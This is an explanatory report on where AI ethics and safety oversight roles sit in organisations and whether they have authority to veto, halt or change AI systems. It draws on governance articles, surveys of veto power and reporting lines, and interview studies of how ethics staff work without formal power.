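# Where AI ethics and safety oversight roles sit in organisations, and whether they can stop or change a system

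## What oversight roles are, where they can sit and what they can decide

Companies and public bodies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to appoint people to manage its risks, such as discrimination, leaks of private data and unintended behaviour. An oversight role is a person, team or committee responsible for the ethics or safety of an organisation's AI systems. Job titles don't reliably show how much authority a role has. One head of responsible AI may be able to hold back a product, while another can only write a memo about it.

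In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Joseph Wallace, who runs data and AI governance at Adobe, argues that the central question is who has the authority to stop a model when it does something it shouldn't. He says that in most companies nobody does, or nobody close enough to the developers to matter. He calls ethics officers, data councils and responsible AI teams "completely necessary but merely advisory". But "advisory" and "authority" can each refer to several quite different situations.

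### The kinds of role

An ethics officer is usually one person who judges whether a proposed use of AI is acceptable, not just lawful. A responsible AI lead tends to run a team that handles more practical work, such as tests, templates, training and reviews. Grace Yee holds that job at Adobe. Adobe (2026) lists her as Senior Director of Ethical Innovation, and she oversees the company's AI ethics committee and board.

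A chief AI officer often has to promote AI as well as check it. OMB, the White House budget office, requires United States federal agencies to name a chief AI officer to "champion" their AI goals. The same official must also ensure that the agency complies with AI policy, as Brookings notes in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*; at least 57 agencies had one by July 2024.

Review committees include staff from several departments and examine proposed systems case by case. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) describes how the drugmaker AstraZeneca pairs such a committee with a separate advice service. Its AI Resolution Board approves high-risk uses, while its Responsible AI Consultancy Service advises teams that want guidance and leaves approval to the board.

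A board committee, unlike other oversight bodies with similar names, is made up of company directors. They can replace the chief executive, so on paper nobody inside the company has more power. But many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, a weakness that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) raise in *How to design an AI ethics board*.

Outside advisory boards draw on academics, former officials and campaigners. Google closed one a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its members. Schuett and colleagues could find only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. It can overturn the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, but not its decisions to release AI systems.

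### Placement

A role's placement means its seniority, department and reporting line. The senior executive level, often called the C-suite, consists of the chief executive and the other executives who run the whole organisation. Yee, a senior director, and Wallace, a director, work below it. Schuett and colleagues argue that rank matters most when a body can only advise, because its influence then depends on whether executives take it seriously. Spink and Davis would give ultimate ownership of AI governance to a senior executive for much the same reason.

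Organisations assign primary responsibility for AI governance to different departments. Spink and Davis cite a survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in which that responsibility lay with privacy in 22% of cases, legal and compliance in another 22%, information technology in 17% and data governance in 10%. Each department has its own limitations. Privacy staff know how to assess risks to personal data but know less about assessing bias. Technology departments understand the systems, but they often install them too, which means they are checking their own work.

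The reporting line is the chain of managers who direct, assess, pay and can dismiss the holder of a role. Wallace emphasises it most. At Adobe, he writes, every AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee "with escalation authority" reports into the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. This is meant to keep the people who can reject a system from working for those who gain from its approval.

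### What a role can decide

Suppose a software company builds a model that decides which customers get refunds, and a reviewer discovers that it turns down people who write in imperfect English far more often than others with the same complaint. What happens next depends on her decision authority, meaning what she can decide herself rather than only recommend. In a company with no special rules on the matter, the possibilities are roughly as follows.

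| Degree | What the reviewer can do | Who can override her |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Record the fault in the model's file | The product head, who can launch without reading it |
| Advise | Recommend against launch | The product head, by declining the advice |
| Escalate | Take the matter to someone more senior | Whoever receives it; a manager in between can also sit on it |
| Delay | Hold the launch for a set time or until a review ends | An executive who controls the timetable; otherwise the delay runs out |
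| Veto | Refuse approval, so that the model cannot launch | The chief executive or the board of directors |
| Suspend | Switch the model off after launch | A senior executive who can order a restart |
| Order a change | Require retraining, a filter or a human check on refusals | The chief executive or the board; engineers can also blunt the order by doing little |

The order is not strict, since an engineer on night duty may be able to switch a system off but have no say in whether it launches. But there is a real break between escalation and delay. A reviewer who can only document, advise and escalate may find the fault in the refund model, but the launch goes ahead unless someone else acts. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight, which they associate with monitoring, detection and remedy, from control, which includes the capacity to constrain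 or end an action. They conclude that oversight meant to prevent a failure also requires control.

The power to delay a release can matter more than it seems, because a product with a fixed launch date may lose a good deal if it has to wait a few weeks. Schuett and colleagues mention delay as a fallback for an ethics board that cannot veto.

A veto needs rules about who may start the process, how many votes it takes and how long it lasts. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) offers a sample charter for a university committee. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative can raise a case. The committee then has 30 days, and five of its eight members must vote for the veto. It publishes its decisions with written reasons.

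Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company could let its directors override an ethics board's decision only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached. They note that an outside board can make its decisions binding by contract, but if the company ignores them, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach. Making an internal committee's decisions legally binding is very difficult and perhaps impossible, so an internal veto lasts only as long as the company's leaders choose to honour it.

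US federal agencies must "safely discontinue" high-impact AI that fails minimum risk practices unless the agency's chief AI officer issues and publishes a waiver, according to the legal summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The official who promotes AI in the agency therefore also decides who is exempt from the rules, and the main restraint is that waivers must be published. Organisations can also decide in advance when a system should stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which the board or a governance council sets the conditions that trigger an automatic breaker, so nobody has to argue for a stop when a problem arises.

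Adobe's *GenAI Built for Business* (2024) describes the company's own review process, which comes close to the last degree, an ordered change. A product team submits an ethics assessment at the start of development. If the AI Ethics Review Board judges the feature high-risk, the team works with ethics staff to reduce the risk, for instance by adding training data, building filters or retraining the model, and repeats this until the feature meets Adobe's principles. Adobe doesn't specify who decides when the feature meets them. The board "may" carry out a final review before testing with customers begins.

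Elsewhere Adobe calls the board a "sounding board", and in an article for Fast Company Middle East the company says its members can ask questions and share improvements. But an Adobe director told a summit in February 2026 that every new AI tool must go through the board, as Business Today reported in *From can we to should we* (2026). Adobe's public descriptions fit a board that teams must consult but need not obey at least as well as they fit one with a veto.

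### Powers that are easy to confuse

A veto is the power to refuse approval before release. Stop authority is the power to suspend a system, test or training run that is already going. A reviewer can have one without the other. If the refund model's fault shows up only when real customers start writing in, a reviewer who could only refuse approval cannot suspend the model.

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a sister model. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on July 1, after the company had trained a new safeguard. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt a running system and against whose objection, opens with this episode. The episode also raises the question of who decides that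 a halted system may start again, which never comes up with a veto.

Perez had two language models code incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. That share is probably an overestimate, since a system halted early may never enter such a database. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical means for one. With informational and economic harms, such as the refund model's, someone could usually have intervened in practice, but nobody had clear authority to do so. Perez also compared the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no provision in any of them for halting a model already in operation.

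People who have the power to stop a system may also fail to use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, where his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, though any of them could have done so without expertise or permission. He died ten days later.

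Hesitation to use a stop power is more calculated in an office than at a station. Wallace explains why in *Nobody Is Incentivized to Do AI Governance (Yet)* (2026). A governance team flags a feature, the review takes three weeks, the schedule slips and the product manager misses a target. Nobody loses a job over the data decision, but somebody gets a bad appraisal for the delay. People who have seen that happen will hesitate to use a stop power, whatever the charter allows. Conversely, Schuett and colleagues point out that members of a powerless board can publish their objections or resign, and that a company which fears the publicity may give way.

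Confusing authority with independence is the most harmful mistake about oversight roles. Independence means protection from people who gain when a system goes ahead. A product head has full authority over the refund model but is not independent, because they gain from its success. An outside professor on an advisory panel may be entirely independent but unable to change the system. Internal committees often lack both authority and independence. Schuett and colleagues observe that management can disband them at will and that their members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome.

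### The three lines

Banks and many other large organisations arrange these duties in "three lines", a model maintained by The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI applies it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line, which is responsible for the risk, consists of the teams that build or use a system and their managers, up to the executive in charge of product or research. The second line consists of risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, often under a chief risk officer, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, a permanent unit that examines whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

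At Adobe, the named owners are in the first line and Wallace's steering committee is in the second. Wallace does not include internal audit.

The model is clearer about how independent each role is than about what each role has the power to decide. Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it supports decision-makers and has no decision power of its own. Internal auditors have the best protection of anyone inside the company, but their job is to report what they find. If they found the fault in the refund model, they would tell the directors, who could then act, perhaps some weeks later. Auditors can also lose their independence. Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture them, and The IIA asks for safeguards whenever a head of audit takes on second-line work.

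Most of the objections to the model that Schuett collects concern the second line. Critics say its staff work close to the people chasing profit and can pick up their appetite for risk. They may also lack the expertise to challenge the first line, or not notice that the first line chooses what they see. The model is still popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those familiar with it said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The model is best read as a description of who checks whom, which leaves open whether any of the checkers can stop a system.

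### One harmful model in two companies

Suppose now that the refund model has launched, and that an analyst in customer support notices the pattern in its third week.

In a company built as Wallace describes, the analyst can look up who owns the model, so the owner cannot claim that it was another team's job. If the owner won't fix the fault, perhaps because the refusals are saving money, the analyst can go to the steering committee. The committee's chain of command runs to the head of trust and security, who has no launch target that depends on the model. The separate reporting line is meant to get complaints to people with no obvious reason to bury them.

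"Escalation authority", on an ordinary reading, is the power to refer a matter to someone more senior, not the power to switch a system off. Wallace ends his article by calling for a governance function "with explicit authority to stop an AI deployment", but he never says that Adobe's committee has that authority. He does not explain who sits on the committee, who can overrule it or whether it has ever halted a system. It is also unclear whether the model would keep refusing refunds while the executives argued. If the product head can appeal to the chief executive, the decision falls to someone who answers for revenue as well as safety. The separate reporting line would then secure a fair hearing for the concern, but would not guarantee that the system is stopped.

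If the same analyst worked at a company where the reviewer of AI systems reports to the product head, the analyst would tell the reviewer, and she would tell her boss, who set the launch date, writes her appraisal and controls her budget. He may well do the right thing, since a discriminatory refund model is bad for the product too. But if he prefers to wait until the quarter closes, nobody above him will hear about the problem unless the reviewer bypasses him. This reporting line would also weaken a formal veto or stop power, because she would have to use it against the man who decides her pay, and he could ask senior management to take it away.

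Wallace's other writing suggests that his programme at Adobe relies more on influence than his article about stopping models implies. In *AI governance*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, he insists that governance "is not a control function" and that it works through people, proximity and persuasion. In *How to Make AI Governance Effective Long Before a Review* (2026), he wants a named person responsible for every system, "Not a committee", and limits built into the software in place of most approvals, with human review only for high-risk cases. These positions are compatible with the authority to stop a model if the programme normally uses persuasion and keeps that authority for serious problems.

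There is a decent argument for limiting reviewers' power. If they have power over everything, they can slow an organisation so much that people bypass them. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, describes a financial firm that went from unchecked use of generative AI to paralysis, after which unsanctioned use returned. Spink and Davis would keep central approval for high-risk uses and delegate the rest, as long as delivery teams are not the only people approving their own systems.

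Wallace claims that most oversight roles are merely advisory, but he gives no count and cites no survey. He is a practitioner describing his own trade, and as a governance director he has some interest in governance directors having more power. He also offers a plausible explanation, which is that managers who answer for revenue would rather not have an overseer with the authority to hold up a launch. His claim is therefore an informed judgement about companies he mostly sees from outside. Surveys in which most such roles lack a veto are a better test of it, as are the few organisations that have given someone the power to say no.

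## What surveys show about seniority, reporting lines and veto power

Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, come closest to testing Wallace's claim that most oversight roles can only advise. They asked senior people at 351 organisations which oversight roles their organisation had, and about the rank, reporting line and decision-making power of the most senior one. Of the 285 who answered the question about authority, 58 (about one in five) said the role could veto or approve AI systems. Wallace's claim therefore looks broadly right, though the exact share depends on which respondents one counts.

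Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School in Zurich and Ortopah Kojo Botchey, an independent researcher, posted the study as a preprint in February 2026. The journal *Businesses* later published a peer-reviewed version. The preprint has the detailed counts. In the journal abstract, Frimpong reports the same 351 organisations and four types of governance.

### The sample and the questions

No register lists the organisations that have AI oversight roles, so Frimpong and Botchey spent seven months building their own list. They searched company websites, annual reports, LinkedIn and job advertisements for phrases such as "responsible AI lead" and "AI ethics officer". An organisation qualified if it visibly used AI or showed some concern with governing it, for instance by advertising an oversight job. The researchers emailed a questionnaire to senior staff found through these searches (targeted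 sampling) and encouraged them to forward it to other qualified people (snowball sampling).

The researchers found organisations by searching for job titles, so a company with no oversight role and no public position on AI was less likely to make the list. The survey therefore probably overstates how common the roles are. A smaller problem is that forwarding the survey could have led to double counting, because the researchers counted each response as a separate organisation, even if two came from colleagues. Frimpong and Botchey don't claim that the sample is representative, and they call their prevalence figures indicative.

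The sample covers a range of regions, sectors and organisation sizes. Europe accounted for 37% of it and North America for 22%, with the rest spread over Asia-Pacific, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The largest sector was banking, finance and insurance, with 68 organisations, followed by government with 43. There were 157 organisations with fewer than 250 employees and 121 with at least 1,000. About 73% already used AI and 14% planned to within 18 months. The remaining 13% did neither, although the entry rules required organisations to be using or introducing AI.

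Respondents had to hold a senior post connected with AI, such as chief information officer, head of data or head of risk. Some of them presumably manage the oversight role they described, and some may hold it themselves. A chief technology officer who calls the ethics lead "influential" may be right, but the ethics lead might disagree. The researchers did not check the answers against organisation charts or ask for an example of a veto being used.

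Respondents picked one of five answers to the question "How much decision-making authority does the role have?", where "the role" is the highest AI governance role in the organisation.

| Answer | Responses | Share of all 351 | Share of the 285 who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: can veto or approve AI systems | 58 | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Moderate: advisory role but influential | 113 | 32.2% | 39.6% |
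| Low: limited to documentation or compliance | 56 | 16.0% | 19.6% |
| Very low: symbolic role | 39 | 11.1% | 13.7% |
| Not sure | 19 | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| No valid answer | 66 | 18.8% | – |

These options are cruder than the degrees of authority that run from documenting a fault to ordering a change. The top answer combines "veto" with "approve", so a manager who signs every release form could honestly choose it without ever having been free to refuse. The second answer has a similar flaw, because an adviser whom everybody ignores could only choose "symbolic". The researchers also did not ask whether anyone could override the role, so a committee whose refusals the chief executive routinely sets aside would count the same as one whose decisions are final.

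So 58 is better read as the number of organisations where a senior person believes the top oversight role has a formal say over approval. Probably fewer have a veto that would hold in a serious dispute.

### Four profiles

Frimpong and Botchey also sorted the organisations into four profiles using cluster analysis, which groups cases with similar answers. The analysis used the number of oversight roles; the seniority, authority and resources of the top role; the breadth of that role's duties; whether the organisation used AI; and how mature the respondent thought its governance was. They chose four groups because four were easy to interpret, and they describe the result as a rough typology. One group, which they call *Symbolic Governance*, has weak and poorly funded roles.

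| Profile | Organisations | Share with none of the listed roles | Mean authority score | Mean self-rated maturity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutionalised Governance | 79 (22.5%) | 1.3% | 3.51 | 3.81 |
| Operational Governance | 113 (32.2%) | 5.3% | 2.78 | 2.57 |
| Symbolic Governance | 87 (24.8%) | 66.7% | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| Governance Absence | 72 (20.5%) | 100% | 0.06 | 2.94 |

The group labels are slightly stronger than the data support. Two-thirds of the "symbolic" group, 58 organisations, reported none of the roles on the researchers' list, so most of the group may have no oversight role at all. Self-rated maturity is a poor guide to whether anyone can veto a system. In the last column, organisations with no oversight role rated their own governance at 2.94 on average, higher than both the symbolic group and the operational group, where nearly all had a role with moderate authority.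 Organisations that have never tried to govern AI may not recognise what they lack, and some may use so little AI that informal arrangements seem adequate.

### Why the share with a veto depends on the denominator

The preprint's percentages are shares of all 351 organisations, including the 66 that gave no valid answer on authority. On that basis, 16.5% of organisations reported an oversight role with a veto. This figure is appropriate for the share of surveyed organisations, provided the missing answers came mostly from organisations with no oversight role. The share of roles with a veto is better calculated from the 285 organisations that answered, which gives 20.4%, or 21.8% if the 19 that were unsure are excluded.

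Frimpong and Botchey's profile table contradicts their statement that these tables cover only organisations with at least one oversight role. Converting its percentages to counts gives 1, 6, 58 and 72 organisations with none of the six kinds of role listed, or 137 in all, which leaves 214 with at least one. But 285 people rated the authority of their top oversight role, so at least 71 of them had not reported having any of the listed roles.

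Some of the 71 may have had a role that the list missed. The questionnaire in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* had a box for "other" roles, but the profile table counts only the six named ones. The table would leave out a privacy officer who also reviews AI, or a chief information officer with an explicit AI mandate, which counts as a top role in the seniority question. In those cases the answers are valid and 285 is the right base.

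The other explanation is that some of the 71 may have had no role to describe. The authority question had no "not applicable" option, so anyone in that position had to skip it or pick another answer, and "symbolic" or "not sure" would be natural choices. If some did, the true share of roles with a veto would be higher than 20%.

The authority scores in the profile table limit how much this matters. The preprint doesn't give the scoring, but it is almost certainly 4 for a veto, 3 for influential advice, 2 for documentation, 1 for a symbolic role and 0 for unsure or blank. On that scoring, the individual answers add up to 722, and so do the four group averages multiplied by the group sizes. The institutionalised group averages 3.51, so at least 40 of its 79 members must have a veto, and only one of the 79 lacks a listed role. That leaves at most 18 vetoes for the other three groups. Even if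 all 18 came from organisations with no listed role, and the one institutionalised organisation without a role also had a veto, 39 vetoes would still belong to the 214 organisations with a listed role.

Between 39 and 58 of those 214 (18% to 27%) therefore have a veto, depending on how the odd answers are interpreted. The concentration of vetoes in the institutionalised group is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used authority as one of the criteria for forming the groups.

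### Rank and reporting lines

Of the 284 people who answered the question on seniority, 22 (7.7%, or 6.3% of the full sample) said their top oversight role was in the C-suite. Another 95 named a vice president or director, 58 a senior manager and 48 a manager. In 43 organisations the top role was a committee without a formal leader, and 18 respondents were unsure.

A senior job title doesn't settle how senior the role is either. The preprint's regional percentages, converted to counts, imply that 39 organisations had a chief AI officer. Only 22 respondents placed their top role in the C-suite, even though that answer listed chief AI officer as its first example. At least 17 organisations with a chief AI officer therefore ranked their top role lower, were unsure or left the question blank. Some respondents may have filled in the form carelessly. It would also be unsurprising if some companies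 had given people the title without a place in senior leadership.

The most common of the 282 answers about reporting lines was "not sure" (79). The others were the chief risk officer (48), the chief information or technology officer (32), a human resources executive (30), the board of directors (29), the chief executive (27), the chief compliance officer (21) and the chief data officer (16).

Among the 203 who could name a reporting line, about a third named risk or compliance, a little over a quarter named the board or the chief executive, and roughly another quarter named a technology or data chief. This last arrangement resembles the refund company where the reviewer reports to the product head. The human resources figure is harder to explain, but it may come from organisations that mainly use AI in hiring or that think of AI governance as staff training.

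Under the entry rules, respondents were supposed to have a comprehensive awareness of their organisation's reporting systems, yet 79 of them, more than a quarter of those who answered, were not sure what this reporting line was. "Not sure" was a sensible answer if the organisation had no such role, but where the role did exist, a reporting line that senior colleagues can't identify is unlikely to give a reviewer much protection.

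Many top roles also combine a wide range of duties with a small staff. About 64% had mixed duties, such as strategy, ethics, risk, audit and training. Sixty-five organisations had a governance team of five or more, and 69 had a team of two to four. Frimpong and Botchey write that over half had dedicated teams, but this excludes the 57 respondents who were unsure. With them included, the figure is 47%. A team of three that also runs the training programme may rarely use its veto because it has no time to examine most systems.

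### Vetoes below the senior executive level

Frimpong and Botchey don't publish a table of rank against authority, so the survey doesn't directly show whether a director is less likely to have a veto than a chief officer. But 58 top roles had a veto and only 22 were in the C-suite, so at least 36 roles outside the C-suite had one.

There were 262 roles outside the C-suite. If every C-suite role had a veto, 36 of the 262 (14%) had one too. If no C-suite role had a veto, 58 of them (22%) did. If vetoes were equally common in both groups, about 20% of the roles in each had one.

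This calculation assumes that the same organisations answered both questions, which is only nearly true because one question drew 284 valid answers and the other 285. It also treats the role as outside the C-suite for the 18 respondents who were unsure of its rank. If all 18 roles were in the C-suite, and everyone in the C-suite had a veto, the minimum would fall to 18 vetoes among 244 roles, or 7%.

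Committees are a bigger complication, because the 262 roles include the 43 committees without a formal leader, and a committee seems a likely place to find a veto. The C-suite roles, committees and unsure cases total 83, so they could account for all 58 vetoes. The published totals therefore don't rule out the possibility that no individual director or manager in the survey had a veto, though that is very unlikely.

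The survey answers show that an organisation can give a veto to a role outside the C-suite, and some senior respondents believe theirs has. This is uncommon, as between 78% and 86% of those roles had no reported veto. Every answer concerns the highest role in its organisation, so the survey does not cover the analysts and reviewers further down, who are often the first to see a fault.

Frimpong and Botchey have no data on whether organisations with a veto released fewer discriminatory models or had fewer accidents. In the preprint, they nonetheless assert that authority, seniority and institutional backing shape the effectiveness of governance more than the mere existence of a role does. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a survey with no measure of effectiveness can't establish it, as they acknowledge in the limitations section. They are more careful in the journal abstract, where they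 leave the link between governance and outcomes to future research. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), a report from the British standards body BSI, similarly finds little evidence in the wider field that any one arrangement consistently outperforms the others or best prevents failures.

### Who takes the final decision

A veto is worth less if someone else has final authority. In *When Tech Leads and Legal Follows*, Carbone (2026) reported interim results from a survey of 262 senior leaders in the United States and Canada by the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of dispute resolution. The chief technology or information officer had final authority over new AI systems in 57% of cases, and the chief legal officer had it in 5%.

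The research firm iResearch ran the survey for the AAA. Sasha Carbone, the association's general counsel, concludes that companies should involve their lawyers earlier. Her job might predispose her to that conclusion, but that doesn't make the figure wrong. If the sample leaned towards any profession, it was probably law, since general counsel were among those surveyed, and lawyers seem unlikely to understate their own importance.

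The 57% comes from the first half of the responses, however, and the second half differed. In the interim results, technology teams contributed to governance decisions in 91% of organisations, and legal or compliance teams in 29%. The American Arbitration Association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) gives final figures of 80% and 35%, based on 500 people. For the totals to move that far, the figures among later respondents must have been about 68% for technology and 42% for legal or compliance. The share naming a technology chief as the final authority may also have fallen.

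If that share stayed near half, some of the 58 vetoes may not be final. A company can give an oversight role a formal veto and still let its technology chief approve the system anyway. Such a company would correctly appear in the first survey as having a veto and in the second as leaving the final decision to the technology chief.

Other surveys asked more loosely who is responsible for AI or its governance. HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI*, produced with the technology company Altimetrik, covers 505 senior executives at very large companies. Asked who is ultimately accountable for AI strategy and outcomes, 37% named the technology chief or function, 22% a chief AI officer, 17% the heads of business functions and 6% the chief executive or executive committee. When HFS asked who leads the discussion after an AI project succeeds or fails, 20% named the chief executive or executive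 team. HFS interprets the difference as a sign that accountability rises to the top only after something goes wrong, but the second question also covered successes, and leading a discussion about a failure is different from being accountable for it.

PwC's *2025 Responsible AI survey* (2025) covered 310 American business leaders in the autumn of 2025, and 56% said that information technology, engineering, data or AI teams led their responsible AI work. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice and assurance on AI, welcomes this because it puts responsibility near the people who build the systems. Those teams are the first line in the three-lines model, so a company that lets them lead governance gains speed and technical knowledge but loses some independence.

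McKinsey, another consulting firm, and Stanford University's AI Index surveyed nearly 500 respondents between December 2025 and January 2026, according to MUFG (2026), a bank that summarised the results for clients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that information security had primary responsibility for AI governance in 21% of organisations, risk and compliance in 19%, dedicated AI governance roles in 17%, data and analytics in 13%, engineering in 8% and legal in 6%. Another 5% had no responsible function, down from 9% a year earlier. Engineering and data together come to 21%, far below PwC's 56%.

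Much of that difference probably comes from the answer options. PwC's respondents could choose "IT/Engineering" but not information security or dedicated AI governance staff, so people in those jobs may well have picked the nearest technical department. The choice of respondents also matters. Privacy departments tied for first place in the survey of privacy professionals that Spink and Davis cite, but they don't come close in any of these other surveys.

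The figures for chief executives also vary. HFS found that 6% of companies place accountability with the chief executive or executive committee. Yet 21% of the chief executives in the AAA survey said they had final authority over deployment, and 31% of those in BSI's research said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. The questions differ, so the three figures don't strictly conflict. But chief executives seem more inclined than other executives to see the chief executive as in charge of AI. BSI sells training in an AI management standard that calls for clear leadership accountability.

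Across these surveys, technology executives and technical teams come up often as the owners of AI decisions, and lawyers seldom do. None of the surveys puts a majority of AI governance with a dedicated oversight role. The clearest sign of movement is the AI Index's figure for such roles, which rose from 14% to 17% of organisations in a year. (The report's own highlights describe this as growth of 17%, which misreads the chart.)

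### Stopping a system that is already running

Frimpong and Botchey asked about approving AI systems but not about suspending them after launch, so their 58 vetoes are not evidence of whether anyone could stop a system already in use.

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, came closer to asking whether oversight staff can stop a system. In its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), which covers more than 3,400 professionals around the world, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* adds that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

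An organisation may be able to shut a system down quickly even if the person surveyed doesn't know how long it would take. A privacy specialist may have no idea, for example, while a colleague in operations could do it in minutes. ISACA also sells qualifications in AI audit, security and risk, so it has a reason to publicise the gap. Still, these are the people an organisation would turn to in an incident. The question was also about speed, so even a confident answer wouldn't show who may give the order. ISACA considers that essential, and warns that an organisation is weaker than its policies suggest if it can't quickly establish who can halt a process and under what conditions.

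*The AI Governance Gap*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), reports that 72% of organisations applied governance while developing and testing AI systems, but only 44% did so when monitoring them after launch. A third had a clear escalation process for when a system goes wrong, while 42% handled such incidents informally, case by case. Among organisations that used AI extensively, 63% had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those with limited use. The AAA's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It* reports that extensive users were also far more likely to specify who decides when someone raises an incident. Organisations may specify this only after they have used AI enough to need it, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show which came first.

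## How ethics staff in technology companies work without formal power

Roughly four in five of the top oversight roles in Frimpong and Botchey's survey had no reported veto. Two teams of researchers have asked ethics staff at technology companies how they get products changed and what happens to them when they try. Both teams report that these staff could usually find and measure a fault in a product but needed the product team's consent to fix it.

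### Two interview studies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 interviews, 21 with current or former responsible AI staff and four with people who worked in machine learning and could give an outside view of ethics staff. Most of the companies had between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

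*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers on ethics teams, and five were contractors or volunteers. The study left out legal and policy staff to focus on the people closest to the products. It treated whether ethics staff had set up regular procedures and whether those procedures had changed any product as separate questions.

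Both teams found participants partly through LinkedIn and referrals from earlier interviewees, then looked for recurring themes in the interviews. Nearly everyone they spoke to was on the ethics side, so the studies are good evidence of how the work is done but weak evidence of how often it fails. They also can't show whether a product manager was wrong to reject a recommendation.

### Getting a product team to agree

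Suppose the reviewer of the refund model can only advise the company. A proper fix for the model's bias against imperfect English needs new training data and six more weeks, and the product manager controls the engineers, the budget and the timetable. His superiors judge him on whether the product launches on time and how many people use it. The fix would damage those results, and none of his targets cover the customers it would help. He may also have little freedom to delay the launch, since Ali and colleagues found that executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations.

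Ethics staff have no figure comparable to the few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, that guide company decisions. Ali and colleagues found these staff under pressure to justify their work in the same terms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that restraining the platform would cost less than leaving it alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who agreed to run a fairness test would ask what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

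Ethics staff without formal power have to rely on their colleagues' cooperation. In one study, a man used to find out who had the most influence on a product team so that he could get that person into the room when he presented his results. A woman said she limited her messages to engineers because each request used up some of the goodwill she needed. Another participant rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help teams make a better product. Staff also focused on teams that were already interested and sometimes gave up on the rest, so whether a fault got attention could depend on which team had built the system.

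Frequent reorganisations make it harder for ethics staff to work without formal power. One intern had three bosses in three months. A reviewer who relies on good relationships with engineers may have to build new ones after a reorganisation, while a manager with formal authority keeps it.

Ahlawat and colleagues report that legal risk was the most effective argument. One participant said that if a single lawyer called a change a regulatory requirement, executives' objections would not matter. Product quality was the next best argument, since a chatbot that invents facts or insults people is also a bad product. A public scandal or a tense election could help too, because product teams then briefly let ethics staff do whatever seemed necessary. The reviewer of the refund model could strengthen their case by describing the refusals as errors, which they are, and asking a lawyer whether the refusals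 break discrimination law.

Some ethics staff think this division of power is right. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as supplying good information, and one said that product managers should make the final decision because they also have to weigh cost and usefulness. That view is reasonable when the customers who are harmed also benefit, but less convincing when the harm falls on people whose departure the company would hardly notice.

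### Which faults get fixed, and when

Ethics staff who can't require a review have to wait for a team to ask for one, and teams often ask late. Ali and colleagues heard of teams that consulted ethics staff after training a model, shortly before its release. Changing the training data is an ordinary choice at the design stage, but shortly before launch it causes a delay, which gives the product manager a strong reason to refuse.

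Ethics staff adjust to being brought in late. One engineer interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had largely stopped recommending new data and concentrated on repairs that were still possible at the end. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures was brought in before a major launch and told that three months were left and that the findings would make no difference. Product teams under such pressure favour quick repairs, such as lists of blocked words, which do not change the model itself. One company rushed out such a list before public demonstrations, and it broke other systems.

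Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) still described ethics reviews as optional "add-ons" near the end of design, too late to have much influence on the choice of data or the model's structure.

The need for consent also affects which harms staff raise. *Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that the ethics work that survived was mostly work that a regulator might demand, that affected a great many users or that answered a crisis. Work on explainability and users' control over their own experience fared badly. One participant had worked on explaining systems to users until the team moved to legal compliance, after which it served the company and its regulators more than users. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because it was too small a share of the platform to affect the product team's main targets.

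By this logic, the refund model's fault would have a good chance of being fixed if the law clearly forbade it, but would probably stay if it was lawful, affected few customers and saved money. A product manager on one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was virtually no way to get fairness work done when it hurt the product and there was no legal risk.

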